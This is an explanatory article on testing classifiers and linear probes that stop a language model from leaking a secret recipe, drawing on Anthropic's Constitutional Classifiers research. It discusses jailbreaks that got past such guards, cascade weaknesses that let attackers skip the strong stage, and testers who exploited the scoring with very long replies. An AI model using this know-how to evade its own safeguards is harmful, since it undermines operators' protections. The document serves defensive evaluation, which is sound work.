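A linear probe takes the least computation of any first stage because it reuses activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text and normally discards. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. In one example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

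An earlier Anthropic post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes that read only the request. Averaging the activations over the whole text worked badly on long inputs, because a short harmful passage got lost in the rest. A moving average worked better:

Eₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 Eₜ₋₁,

where *sₜ* is the score at token *t*, and the verdict depends on the highest *E* so far. If 80 tokens of hygiene advice score 0.05 each and the recipe's tokens score 0.90, *E* reaches 0.48 at the first recipe token and 0.69 at the second. A longer opening wouldn't change that, provided it leaves the recipe's own scores alone.

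The later system applies probes to the reply as well, and its training deals directly with harmless openings. Suppose two replies begin with the same hygiene tip, and only one goes on to the recipe. If training labels every token with the verdict on the whole exchange, the tip is harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to score it at 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token by

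wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ),

where *zₜ* is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is 1. If the tip scores −3 and the recipe 3, an error on a recipe token counts about 400 times as much as one on a token of the tip. The probe can then treat the tip as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless reply still gets a large weight, so training discourages false alarms too.

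The averaging stops a single odd token from blocking a reply, but it might also make the probe miss a one-word secret. A restaurant that uses such a probe should test it on "The secret is celeriac". The restaurant would need access to the model's activations, which usually means running an open model itself.

In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. The verdict on escalated exchanges combines the probe's score (weighted 55%) with that of a separate classifier (45%). The combination did better than either alone on a fixed set of jailbreaks, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This is the reverse of the ReNeLLM result, where one guard did both jobs. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the same jailbreaks they used to measure success, which would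 slightly inflate the combination's results.

### How strong the red-teaming evidence is

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid people to attack, or red-team, each version of the system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Computation, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
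|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and plausible. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. The drop is about 32% relative to the older system in this table. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two versions before it.

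The evidence on robustness is weaker than the rates suggest. If the exchange classifier were exactly as easy to break as the older pair, and every attempt had the same chance of success, 15 vulnerabilities would still split at least this favourably about 25% of the time. For the final system, with 1 vulnerability against 13, the chance is about 15%. The researchers also changed the protected model, four of the questions and the rewards between rounds. These counts alone therefore don't establish that the final system is the strongest, though it may well be.

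No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, though that result depends on who was trying. Participants hadn't found any for the cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated method found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

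Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had given this warning about their own early probes. None of their test attacks targeted the probes. They generated about 4,000 by disguising a fixed set of dangerous questions, and the other roughly 2,500 came from people attacking a different model who knew nothing about the probes. The researchers also noted that an attacker who evades detection by the weak first stage never has to face the strong one. The later red-teaming tested probes under direct attack, but only within one programme.

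Resistance to universal jailbreaks is also the wrong standard for a restaurant, because a business with one secret can lose it to a narrow jailbreak. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that a jailbreak led the US government to order the suspension of two Anthropic models, and that Anthropic described this jailbreak as potentially narrow and non-universal.

### What a million replies look like

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose the restaurant belongs to a large chain whose assistant writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 0.1% reveal a recipe. The check has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

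| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a recipe | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,795 flagged replies, or 13.8%, are leaks. Halving the false negative rate to 10% would raise that share only to 15.3%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 62%. The 200 missed leaks are a separate problem that this share does not measure.

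Whether 4,995 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged reply. If each false alarm replaces a booking confirmation with an apology, customers will complain to the chain. If flagged replies instead go to a stronger check that clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the correct flags, about 250 false alarms and 720 correct flags remain. Customers then see far fewer mistakes, but 80 more recipes get out.

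The 0.1% is also an assumption about ordinary traffic. If a working jailbreak spreads online, leaks could rise tenfold in a day while false alarms stay about the same.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the restaurant adds the hygiene tip to 300 leaks that its check flags correctly, and no verdict changes. The flip rate in the test is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it is *p*, the probability of seeing no flips in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

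p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, that is 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the restaurant would need about 3,000 tests without a flip.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 leaks are 30 replies with ten trivial variations each, and the variations of a reply always get the same verdict, the restaurant has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%. The bound also covers only the tip that the restaurant tested, on leaks like those in the test, and an attacker can look for another sentence that gets more leaks past the check.

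### Setting the limits in advance

Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms before they chose their thresholds. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate above the unguarded model's by at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of real multi-turn conversations and 5 points on a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. On single-turn conversations, the limit was 5% in total. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Setting the limits first matters because a team that has already seen the results can always find a limit that its system meets.

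The restaurant could write down something like the following. The numbers are only examples, and a business with more to lose should choose stricter ones.

| Requirement | Test | Passes if | What a pass shows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check reads everything | Log its input for the longest replies and requests | All the text arrives | – |
| A flag stops the text | Send known leaks through the live website | No recipe text appears on screen | – |
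| Added sentences don't matter | 300 independent, correctly flagged leaks per wrapper | At most 1 flip | Flip rate below 1.6% |
| Late recipes don't get through | 50 matched pairs at each depth | At least 45 right at every depth | More than 80% right |
| Customers rarely notice | 5,000 ordinary safe replies | At most 16 false alarms | False positive rate below 0.5% |
| The system resists people | Testers who know how the check works, for an agreed number of hours | Nobody gets the secret ingredient | – |

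The check has to pass every row, because an average can hide an important failure. For example, HaloGuard's equal mix had the better average F1 but the worse onset recall.

The last row has no confidence figure because people learn from each failed attempt, so their attempts aren't independent. The restaurant should instead record the testers' hours and skills. It also has to define a leak precisely. When Sharma and colleagues paid testers according to an automatic score for detail, many of the best attacks exploited the scoring, for instance with very long replies that gained points through length. Checking replies against a list of the secret ingredients, quantities and steps, and having a person read every claimed success, makes such exploits harder.

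### Testing again after every change

A pass applies to one combination of model, prompt, window and guard. Changing any of them can undo it.

- **The model.** A new model may open its replies differently or put the recipe later, so the restaurant should measure onsets again and repeat the attacks on the whole system. A probe needs retraining, because its weights fit the old model's activations.
- **The prompt.** A longer system prompt or policy can leave less room for the reply in the check's input. A reworded grading prompt can change the flip rate, so the wrappers and the matched pairs both need another run.
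- **The window.** The restaurant should rerun every depth and the ordinary safe replies, since even a longer window can make some verdicts worse.
- **The guard.** A new guard needs new thresholds and the full set of tests. If a vendor can update the guard without notice, a fixed sample submitted every week would reveal the change.

Old failures belong in the test set permanently, but passing those tests isn't enough. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back after the US order with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers the technique Anthropic knew about. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can fit a system to a limited set of cases, and they also recommend regular red-teaming by people.

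Somebody also has to confirm that the check is switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were inactive on those chats for 11 months. Testing a classifier's accuracy would not reveal this. The restaurant can guard against it by sending a dummy recipe through every route to the customer each day, including the website, the phone app and any staff version, and raising an alarm if one gets through.
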